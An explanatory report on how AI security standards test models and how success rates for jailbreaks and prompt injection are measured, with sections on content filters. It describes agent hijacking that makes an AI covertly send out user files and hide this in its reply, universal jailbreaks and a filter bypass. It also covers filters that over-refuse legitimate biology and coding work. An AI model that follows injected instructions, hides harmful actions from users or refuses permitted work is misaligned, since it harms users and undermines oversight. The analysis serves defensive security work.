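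AIS-15 has a more basic problem, because it requires mechanisms that enable the model "to clearly distinguish user-provided input instructions from data and system instructions". No known mechanism does this reliably, for the reasons given in the first section, so an auditor who applied "clearly" strictly would have to fail every product on the market. The audit guidance has auditors look for markers around user text, structured formats and separate message roles. A company can have all of these, and pass the audit on that evidence, while its model still follows the instructions in the email.

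Under AIS-05, auditors should also check that testing aligns with "relevant AI security standards". AIS-05 gives the OWASP Top 10 and NIST's risk management framework as examples, but neither sets requirements, so the auditor has to decide what alignment means.

### A score out of 100

The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a non-governmental organisation, publishes a test that ends in a number. World Digital Technology Academy's *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows:

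| Level | What the attacker knows or can use | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| L1, random | Nothing in particular | Ordinary questions on risky subjects, which software rewrites in many versions |
| L2, blind-box | General knowledge of attack techniques | Role play, false premises, a harmful request spread over several turns |
| L3, black-box | The model's replies, or a similar open model | Software that rewrites each prompt in response to the last answer |
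| L4, white-box | The model's weights and structure | Text computed to make a forbidden answer more likely |

Only L3 and L4 contain adaptive attacks in any strong sense. For each level, the tester calculates the attack success rate, *R* = *A*/*N*, where *A* is the number of risky answers and *N* is the total number of answers. The decline rate is *D* = *T*/*N*, where *T* is the number of refusals. The two rates need not add up to 100%. If a model gives 30 risky answers to 1,000 hostile prompts, refuses 900 and answers the other 70 harmlessly, *R* is 3% and *D* is 90%.

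The tester then combines the success rates from the four levels:

*R* = *P*₁*R*₁ + *P*₂*R*₂ + *P*₃*R*₃ + *P*₄*R*₄

The weights *P* add up to 100%, and the final score is *S* = (1 − *R*) × 100. Scores up to 60 are "Normal", 60 to 80 "Qualified", 80 to 90 "Good" and 90 to 100 "Outstanding". The test needs at least 1,000 prompts, including 450 each for L1 and L2. L3 needs at least 100, as does L4 if the tester has access to the model's weights.

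This is far more specific than the clauses in the other schemes, but the score depends heavily on how L1, L2 and L3 are weighted. For a closed model, the Academy suggests 40% each for L1 and L2, and 20% for L3. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time at L1, 5% at L2 and 60% at L3. The combined rate is 0.4 + 2 + 12 = 14.4%, so the model scores 85.6 and is rated "Good", even though L3 attackers, who adapt to its replies, usually succeed. The Academy offers its weights only as an example, so another tester could give L3 half the weight and split the rest equally. The same results would then produce a score of 68.5 and a rating of "Qualified".

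With the suggested weights, a model that resisted every attack at L1 and L2 but none at L3 would score exactly 80. The bands overlap at that score, so the model would be both "Qualified" and "Good".

The decline rate doesn't affect the score, and the method doesn't measure over-refusal. A chatbot that refused every question would therefore be rated "Outstanding", whereas it would fail China's refusal test. Testers may also disagree over which answers count as risky. An attack succeeds if the answer violates the "safety and security standards" in an appendix, but the appendix only lists headings, such as "Guidance on creating phishing emails". One tester might count a general explanation of how phishing works, and another only a ready-to-send email.

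Like China's content test, the method covers only a model's answers, so it would miss a forwarded contract. The World Digital Technology Academy's *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024) covers finished products, with separate clauses on tool use and excessive agency. It requires testing every application, even one built on a thoroughly tested model. Apostol Vassilev, who also led NIST's attack taxonomy, is one of its lead authors.

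### The four questions, put to one clause from each scheme

| Clause | What system is tested? | Against which attacker? | By what procedure? | With what pass criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, control on verification and validation | AI systems within the certificate's scope | The company decides | The company decides and documents it | The company's own |
| AISVS draft, 11.2.4 | The model with its deployed defences | One who designs attacks to beat those defences | Adaptive attacks, with no set number or effort | No measurable loss since the last release |
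| AIUC-1, B001, as LatticeFlow and *Security* summarise it | The AI system under certification | Qualified outside testers who use a recognised taxonomy | Quarterly red teaming | No success rate in either summary |
| Cloud Security Alliance, AIS-09 | The application's input controls | Several types of attack, but no set skill or persistence | Review of documents, filters and red-team reports | The company's policies and applicable law |
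| World Digital Technology Academy, overall score | The model | Four levels of knowledge | At least 1,000 prompts, with minimums for each level | Four rating bands but no stated pass mark |

The Academy's method is the most complete, but a good score may be poor evidence of how well a product with tools resists attack. The AISVS draft has the most realistic attacker, but it also has a criterion that a persistently weak product can meet. None of the five clauses combines these strengths by itself, but a buyer could, for instance by requiring Level 3 adaptive attacks on the finished product and a fixed limit on how many may succeed.

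### Who owns the schemes, who pays and who uses them

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission own ISO/IEC 42001, but independent certification bodies issue the certificates. The company that wants a certificate normally chooses and pays the certification body. Accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers to limit this conflict of interest. Beard describes the standard as an emerging global benchmark.

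Under AIUC-1, too, a vendor that wants a certificate has a commercial reason to prefer a lenient tester, and B001 gives the tester a lot of discretion. AIUC's insurance business could give it a reason to want stricter testing, because an insurer loses money when the agents it covers fail. There is little public evidence of adoption. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* names the automation company UiPath as certified on 9 March and Cisco as a technical contributor. It also quotes Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's head of security, who calls the scheme "a SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is a type of audit report that corporate customers often demand from software suppliers.

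OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance are non-profits that publish their documents for others to use. OWASP suggests using AISVS in design, development, security assessments and procurement, none of which requires a certificate from OWASP. The vendor or a customer can hire the tester, and a customer who does so has more reason to want a thorough job. The AISVS repository has 437 stars on GitHub, but these are bookmarks and don't measure how many companies have passed an assessment.

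The World Digital Technology Academy owns its two standards. The scoring method's 17 lead authors all work for Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that also develops language models, although the reviewers include people from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The method doesn't specify who should run the test or who should pay for it, so a developer can choose the prompts, set the weights, judge its own model's answers and publish the score.

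## How is resistance to these attacks measured?

Testers usually measure resistance by the attack success rate, which depends heavily on whether they count attempts or goals. If a tester tries 50 versions of a hostile email for one goal and only the last one works, the rate is 2% by attempts but 100% by goals.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, but jailbreak studies report the share of goals reached. A goal is usually one forbidden request, such as asking for help with a phishing website, and a tester may try to reach it in hundreds of ways.

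The difference is just as large in real results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. In it, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate for any model, but they succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 tasks, or 35.1%. If a contract capped "the attack success rate" at 5% without specifying whether to count attempts or tasks, the vendor and the customer could reach opposite conclusions about compliance, each using an accurate figure.

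### What a tester has to fix first

Several other choices also change the figure. For an email assistant, a tester would have to settle at least these:

| Choice | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The product as released on 1 December, with its system prompt, tools, filters and randomness settings | A new filter or a new mail tool makes it a different system |
| Attacker's goal | A customer file reaches an outside address | Getting the assistant to send any outside email is easier |
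| Attacker's knowledge | Knows the tools and filters but can't see the model's weights | Someone who knows the filter can write around it |
| Attacker's budget | Two testers for three days, with $2,000 of computing | More time finds more attacks |
| Attempts | Up to 20 per goal | Each attempt is another chance to succeed |
| Attack set | 300 scenarios, with wording written for this assistant | Old attacks may already be in the model's training |
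| Judge of success | A program that checks the log of outgoing mail | A different judge can reach a different verdict on the same run |

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing most of this down before testing, in a "probabilistic threat model" that specifies the exact criteria for success, the range of goals from which the test requests are drawn, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The success rate then estimates the chance that an attack of this kind reaches a goal of this kind, instead of only describing the results of one test.

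### Jailbreak tests judge text, and injection tests judge actions

The replies in a jailbreak test can be hard to judge. A reply about nerve agents might contain a usable recipe, a recipe with the key step missing, or general textbook chemistry. Human readers can tell these apart, but they are slow, so testers often use another language model instead.

Injection tests can often avoid that judgement, because a program can check whether the assistant sent the file. In most of the competition's scenarios, a program first compared the agent's actions with the forbidden one, and a language model then scored whether the agent's final reply hid what had happened. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

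That second condition lowers the rates considerably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result, with attacks succeeding in 8.5% of attempts, but it carried out the harmful action in about 16%. In roughly half of those cases the reply failed the second check, usually because it revealed something about the action. For a company whose contract has been leaked, 16% is the more relevant figure, because the harm occurs whether or not the reply reveals it.

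Concealment matters because a user who doesn't notice an attack won't change a password or call the bank. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) therefore proposes a separate "Covert Success Rate" for attacks that leave no trace in the agent's final reply. In tests on four models, attacks tended to stay hidden when the agent returned to the user's task after carrying out the injected one. A careful test report would give both this rate and the overall success rate.

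Both kinds of test also need to measure how well the system handles ordinary work. For jailbreaks, testers can count unnecessary refusals, as in China's refusal test. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones.

For injection, the natural check is whether the agent finishes the user's task while under attack. An assistant that stops work whenever an email looks suspicious protects the contract but doesn't give the employee a summary. Anyone could then disable the assistant by sending it one hostile email a day.

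### Repeated attempts

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. A stranger who can email an assistant for free can easily make 300 attempts.

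Real attempts are not independent, though, partly because goals differ in difficulty. For example, two assistants could each have an average attack success rate of 1% over 100 goals. On the first, each attempt has a 1% chance of success whatever the goal, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts per goal can expect to achieve about 63 goals. On the second, attempts always succeed for one goal and never for the other 99, so the same attacker achieves only one. A test with a single attempt per goal can't distinguish these two assistants.

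Published results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks:

| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100, probably because some goals were much harder than others. If this variation is the only complication, putting the average rate into the formula can only overstate the result.

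The formula can also be too low or too high for other reasons. Attackers learn from failures, so their 50th attempt may be much better than their first, and the formula then gives too low a figure. An operator may block an account after five suspicious messages, which prevents the remaining attempts and makes the figure too high. A tester who wants to know the success rate after 100 attempts should therefore make 100 attempts, with the product's real limits switched on.

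Ignoring the number of attempts can make a weak attack look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an established rival on one of Meta's Llama 2 models. But Huang and colleagues drew 392 replies per request for their own method and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the rival got a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies.

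Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by itself by sending 160 undisguised requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, the best reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. An auditor who sends each forbidden request once and records a refusal may therefore miss a failure that a user could produce by pressing "regenerate".

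### What a sample can show

If a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 straight failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the rule of three, if there are no successes in *n* independent trials, the true rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

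When some trials succeed, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 90% of 1,000 sampled answers are acceptable, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.9 percentage points. China's content test uses this sample size and a 90% pass mark, so a model that would give acceptable answers 89% of the time still has roughly a one-in-six chance of passing. A second auditor who drew a fresh sample could easily reach the opposite verdict without either auditor having made a mistake.

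Published margins of error can also be wrong. The World Digital Technology Academy's tables for its scoring method are meant to show margins at 95% confidence, but the figures fit a confidence level of about 91%. For an attack success rate of 10% in 1,000 prompts, the Academy gives a margin of ±1.60 percentage points, while the formula for 95% confidence gives ±1.86. For a success rate of 1%, it calls for 7,069 prompts to get within a fifth of the true value, but 95% confidence requires about 9,500.

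The Academy's minimum of 100 prompts for attackers who adapt to the model's replies is a bigger problem, because it gives the most realistic attacks in the test the least precise result. If 20 of the 100 prompts succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%.

All these margins are calculated as if the prompts were a random sample of the attacks the system will face. Nobody has a list of all possible attacks to sample from, and test sets tend to contain families of near-copies. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks that were minor variations on one template, which presented the situation to the model as a simulation with a control panel. The formula treats these like 63 different ideas, although they provide much less information.

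### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successes, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it marks as failures. Even a judge that scores well on both can overstate the success rate when few attacks succeed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity would catch 18 of them, but it would also mark about 29 of the 980 failed attacks as successes. It would report a success rate of about 4.7% instead of 2%, and most of the successes it counted would be false alarms.

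In general, with a true rate *α*,

reported rate = sensitivity × *α* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *α*).

If no attack succeeded, this judge would still flag 3% of replies, so even a perfectly secure product would be expected to fail a 2% limit. Testers who know the judge's error rates can calculate the true rate, which here is (4.7 − 3)/(90 − 3), or about 2%. They can also have people read the flagged replies, in this example 47 instead of all 1,000. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the two harmful replies that the judge missed.

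Repeated attempts make false alarms much more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of safe replies, its errors are independent, and a goal counts as reached when any one of 100 replies is flagged, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on about 95% of goals.

A judge can also be less accurate on one product than on another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and a judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. They also cite a real case in which researchers found that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of answering safely, which their judges often misread as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to check and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

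Sometimes the test questions include ones that models are allowed to answer. One widely cited study used 160 "harmful" requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked its ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case. The original study had reported a success rate above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models, but much of that rate came from answers to permissible questions.

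Using a program to check an assistant's actions is more reliable, but the program can also be wrong. For example, a program that only checks for an email with the contract attached will miss a contract shared through a link.

### New attacks and old ones

The clearest evidence on how much test results depend on the attacker comes from the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which it published in January 2025, describes an experiment with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks that researchers at ETH Zurich developed. Staff tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks.

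Working with the UK AI Security Institute, the team developed new attacks on a random selection of the office tasks. It then tried them on office tasks it had set aside, so it could not have tuned the attacks to the test tasks. Against the same agent, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

An auditor using the published attacks would have reported an attack success rate of 11%, while one with a good red team would have reported 81%. Both figures are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so they don't describe a current product. The gap still suggests that any test using a fixed list of attacks can understate vulnerability. Researchers have since used adaptive attacks to break published defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

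CAISI also looked at five harmful tasks individually. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on the first attempt and 80% within 25 attempts. But the tasks differed greatly in severity. In one, the agent only had to send a harmless email to a stranger, while in another it had to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom note. The attacks rarely succeeded in stealing large amounts of data, but an average gives that theft the same weight as the harmless email. A company would do better to set a separate limit for each kind of harm.

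Fixed lists are still useful because they let testers give every system the same test. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes one such test for jailbreaks, the AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The benchmark first gives a model hazardous requests in plain form, then applies a standard set of common tricks, such as role play and encoding. The same automated judge marks both rounds, and the drop in safety between them is called the "Resilience Gap".

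MLCommons tested 39 text models for its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, and all of them did worse under attack. None earned the grade "Excellent", and three earned "Very Good". MLCommons removed the models' names from these results, so a buyer can't use them to choose a product. The benchmark was still a draft in June 2026.

The Resilience Gap would be a poor pass criterion by itself, because a far more dangerous model can score better by having a smaller gap. For example, a model that gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests and 10% of disguised ones would have a gap of eight points, while one that gave them to 30% and 33% would have a gap of only three. The attacks are also public, so developers can train against them.

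The benchmark also tests one message at a time, as does HarmBench, an older jailbreak benchmark from 2024. Cisco compared single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 models. In the longer conversations, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points against Amazon's Nova Lite. Cisco sells AI security products and gains from alarming results, but that would hardly explain the fall. Testers apparently can't predict one rate from the other, so they need to run both tests.

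Measured resistance also depends on which model the attacks were collected from. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while none that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. A strong model would therefore get a nearly perfect score on a test set collected from weak models, without having been seriously tested.

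The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 mainly reflects how hard it was to find a working attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time. So once somebody has found a working attack, the risk to everyone who receives an email containing it is much higher than 0.5%.

Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But contestants' skills varied widely, and the rates include all their failed experiments, so a patient expert might succeed more often than average.

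Some testers now measure the attacker's costs instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that reliably gets a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. A cost is easier to relate to real attackers than a percentage is, since $300 would deter almost nobody. However, the estimate depends on the testers' skill, and it can drop suddenly if someone publishes a better method.

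### What developers publish about their own models

Developers report many of their security tests in system cards, the documents they issue with new models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat found that Anthropic was the only developer in its comparison to publish prompt-injection results by number of attempts. Single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against an Opus 4.6 agent that operated a computer through its screen. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards switched on. In a coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. The result depends so much on what the model is connected to that "Opus 4.6" is too vague a description of the system tested.

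Newer models have done much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing the July 2026 system card, reports that in another Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. None of the attacks worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of such scenarios, so it does not show that the problem is solved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

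The 2.0% for Opus 5 can be fairly compared with the result for Opus 4.8, but not with the 33.6% that Opus 4.5 scored within ten attempts, unless Gray Swan used the same attacks both times. Even if the attacks differed, some of the drop from 33.6% is surely progress.

Another figure shows why a rate must be reported with its denominator. The consultancy Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives an injection rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in coding, from a test with 200 attempts per scenario. This could be the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, or the share of all attempts that succeeded. In the second case, by the formula for repeated attempts, an attacker who made 200 attempts could succeed in up to 56% of scenarios.

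OpenAI's test results also depend on where the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded when testers typed them into the chat, but more did when they arrived through tools and outside content. The second result matters more to a company that bought the model for an email assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns, and prompt injection, so readers can see which kind of attack each result covers.

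The most useful public figures on prompt injection against Google's models appear to come from outside the company. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro clearly did better on this set of attacks, but the comparison favors it because contestants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

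A similar bias can come from an automated attacker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes an injection test in which Gray Swan's attacking program, Shade, planted instructions in 85 recorded agent sessions. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so it may be less effective against other models. The report warns against comparing models on this test without caution. With 85 sessions, even if no attack succeeded, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

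System cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, so results for the summer's models no longer describe the models many customers use. An auditor has to check that the card covers the model version in the product.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison of attack success rates. First, the rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, so the share of attempts that succeed can't be compared with the share of goals achieved. Second, each test must measure its quantity accurately, with suitable requests and a judge whose errors don't favour one side. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, which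 no statistical test can correct, however many patients take part.

The published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show how far apart honest results can be:

| What testers counted | Source | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, among all attempts in the competition | Dziemian and colleagues | 0.5% |
| Successes when replaying attacks that had beaten at least one model | Dziemian and colleagues | 2.5% |
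| Success with one strong attack | The Decoder | 4.7% |
| Success within ten attempts | The Decoder | 33.6% |
| Tasks that contestants broke at least once | Dziemian and colleagues | 35.1% |
| Success within 100 attempts | The Decoder | 63% |

All six rows describe indirect prompt injection or something close to it, and none is wrong. The model would meet a requirement to keep its attack success rate "below 5%" on the first three rows and fail it on the other three.

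Auditors often can't recalculate a rate later because testers tend to keep only the totals. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier work weren't detailed enough. If testers saved every prompt, reply, action and verdict, along with the exact version of the system, a second auditor could recalculate the rate per attempt or per goal, or have a different judge score the replies.

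## Do content filters work, and can a requirement for them be tested?

Content filters can block most jailbreak attempts on the subjects they cover, and finding a jailbreak that works against the best filters takes a lot of time and effort. Filters are weaker against prompt injection, and skilled attackers have broken nearly every type that researchers have tested seriously. A requirement for a filter is still testable if it limits both the share of attacks that get through and the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks.

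### From request to answer

An operator can check text at several points between a request and its answer:

| Point in the path | Filter | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model reads the user's message | Keyword list | Whether the message contains a listed word | Misses other wordings and blocks harmless uses of the word |
| Before the model reads the user's message | Input classifier | The meaning of the message | Has to judge before there is an answer |
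| Before the model reads an email, web page or tool result | Injection detector | Signs of planted instructions | A hostile instruction can look like ordinary business |
| While the model works out its answer | Activation probe | The model's internal calculations | Needs access to the model's internals |
| While the answer appears on screen | Output classifier | The answer so far | Can miss harm that only shows when read with the question |
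| Before the answer leaves the application | Fixed check in ordinary code | Specific content, such as a password | Covers only what the operator can specify in advance |

A trained classifier classifies text by its meaning instead of by single words. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which might allow the model to explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers for every category, and software translates them, rephrases them and puts them in the style of known jailbreaks. A second language model learns from these labelled examples to score any text for harmfulness, and the system blocks text that scores above a set threshold. The output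 classifier gives a new score after each token, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

An activation probe uses numbers that the protected model calculates anyway as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each of these activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*W*ᵀ*ψ* + *b*)

Here *ψ* is the list of activations, *W* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A probe needs very little computation. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. But a shop that rents its chatbot's model through an online service usually can't see the activations, so it has to rely on the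 supplier for a probe.

Injection detectors are mostly small classifiers too. One exception, MELON, runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary the second time. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags the call, because it probably came from something the agent read.

A filter is a separate check that keeps running after a user's prompts have stopped the model from refusing. According to the security news site SecurityWeek, Anthropic made this point in June 2026, when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Refusal training changes the model itself, and a system-prompt instruction adds text to the model's input, so neither is a filter, although a product description may call all three "guardrails".

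The difference shows up in results. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme against several versions of one system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. With an input classifier as well, the rate fell to 2%, and with both classifiers to 0.5%. (Even the unprotected model's rate was low, probably because many testers had reworded their questions so much that the meaning changed.)

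System-prompt instructions can help with ordinary misuse. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests on its website. But such instructions are a poor defence against a determined attacker, as the tests of published defences below show.

### The two error rates

Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of everything else:

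| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attacks | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 legitimate requests | 4,995 | 994,005 |

The filter classifies nearly every request correctly, but because attacks are so rare, about 84% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. An operator that suspended every user whose request the filter blocked would mostly suspend innocent people. The 950 blocked attackers can also try again, so the number of successful attacks could rise above 50.

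The operator can lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but the filter will also block more legitimate requests. If the filter then caught 99% of attacks but blocked 2% of legitimate requests, it would stop 40 more attacks a day and block about 15,000 more legitimate requests. To reduce both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests, the operator needs a better filter. One that still caught 95% of attacks but blocked only 0.05% of legitimate requests would wrongly block about 500 requests a day instead of 5,000.

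### The evidence for filters

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have the strongest published record. In the first large test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single strategy that would get a protected model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one. Nobody found one, although participants did extract some harmful information. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website, which was too much for a commercial product.

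Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version for chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks not used in training, it blocked 95% of attempts, against 14% for the same model without classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours apply to the prototype, so an auditor shouldn't combine them with these small increases as evidence for one product.

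A public test of a chemical-weapons version followed in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The classifiers held for five days, and then four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had some advantages over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Even so, the result shows that a filter can withstand thousands of hours of testing and still have a serious vulnerability.

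The second generation uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question, because some harmful answers had looked harmless by themselves. It also saves money by working in two stages. A probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the two scores together decide whether to block. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk breaks | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost of the filter (first generation = 100) |
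|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A high-risk break is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak.

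The fall in computing overhead is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filter adds about 1% to computing in total. The gain in security is less certain. If the final version were no better than the two-classifier system, there would still be a 48% chance that 198,000 independent attempts would find at most one break. If it were only as strong as the first generation, that chance would be about 12%. The bounties and questions also changed between tests.

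Anthropic says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% comes from the 2025 study of a different version. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first generation, and compared with that rebuild, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

Outside the bounty programme, experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort. Later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that one automated attack got past Anthropic's deployed biology classifier 92% to 100% of the time on three protected models, while reducing the models' abilities by less than 5%. The test used only 25 harmful prompts and measured the classifier alone, without account bans or later monitoring, but it shows that an attacker with enough resources can defeat the filter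 and keep a capable model.

### What stronger filters cost users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with strict filters for cybersecurity and biology. Its classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that a small classifier error doesn't let a dangerous request through.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the cybersecurity filter. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

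The biology filter was even stricter, and at launch it blocked almost all biology questions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Users can now get help with lab results and symptoms, but the filter still blocks professional work in virology and toxicology. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, quotes Anthropic's launch figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no block. Up to nearly 5% of sessions could therefore have involved one, which is far more than the 0.05% of requests in the earlier study, even allowing for the difference between sessions and requests.

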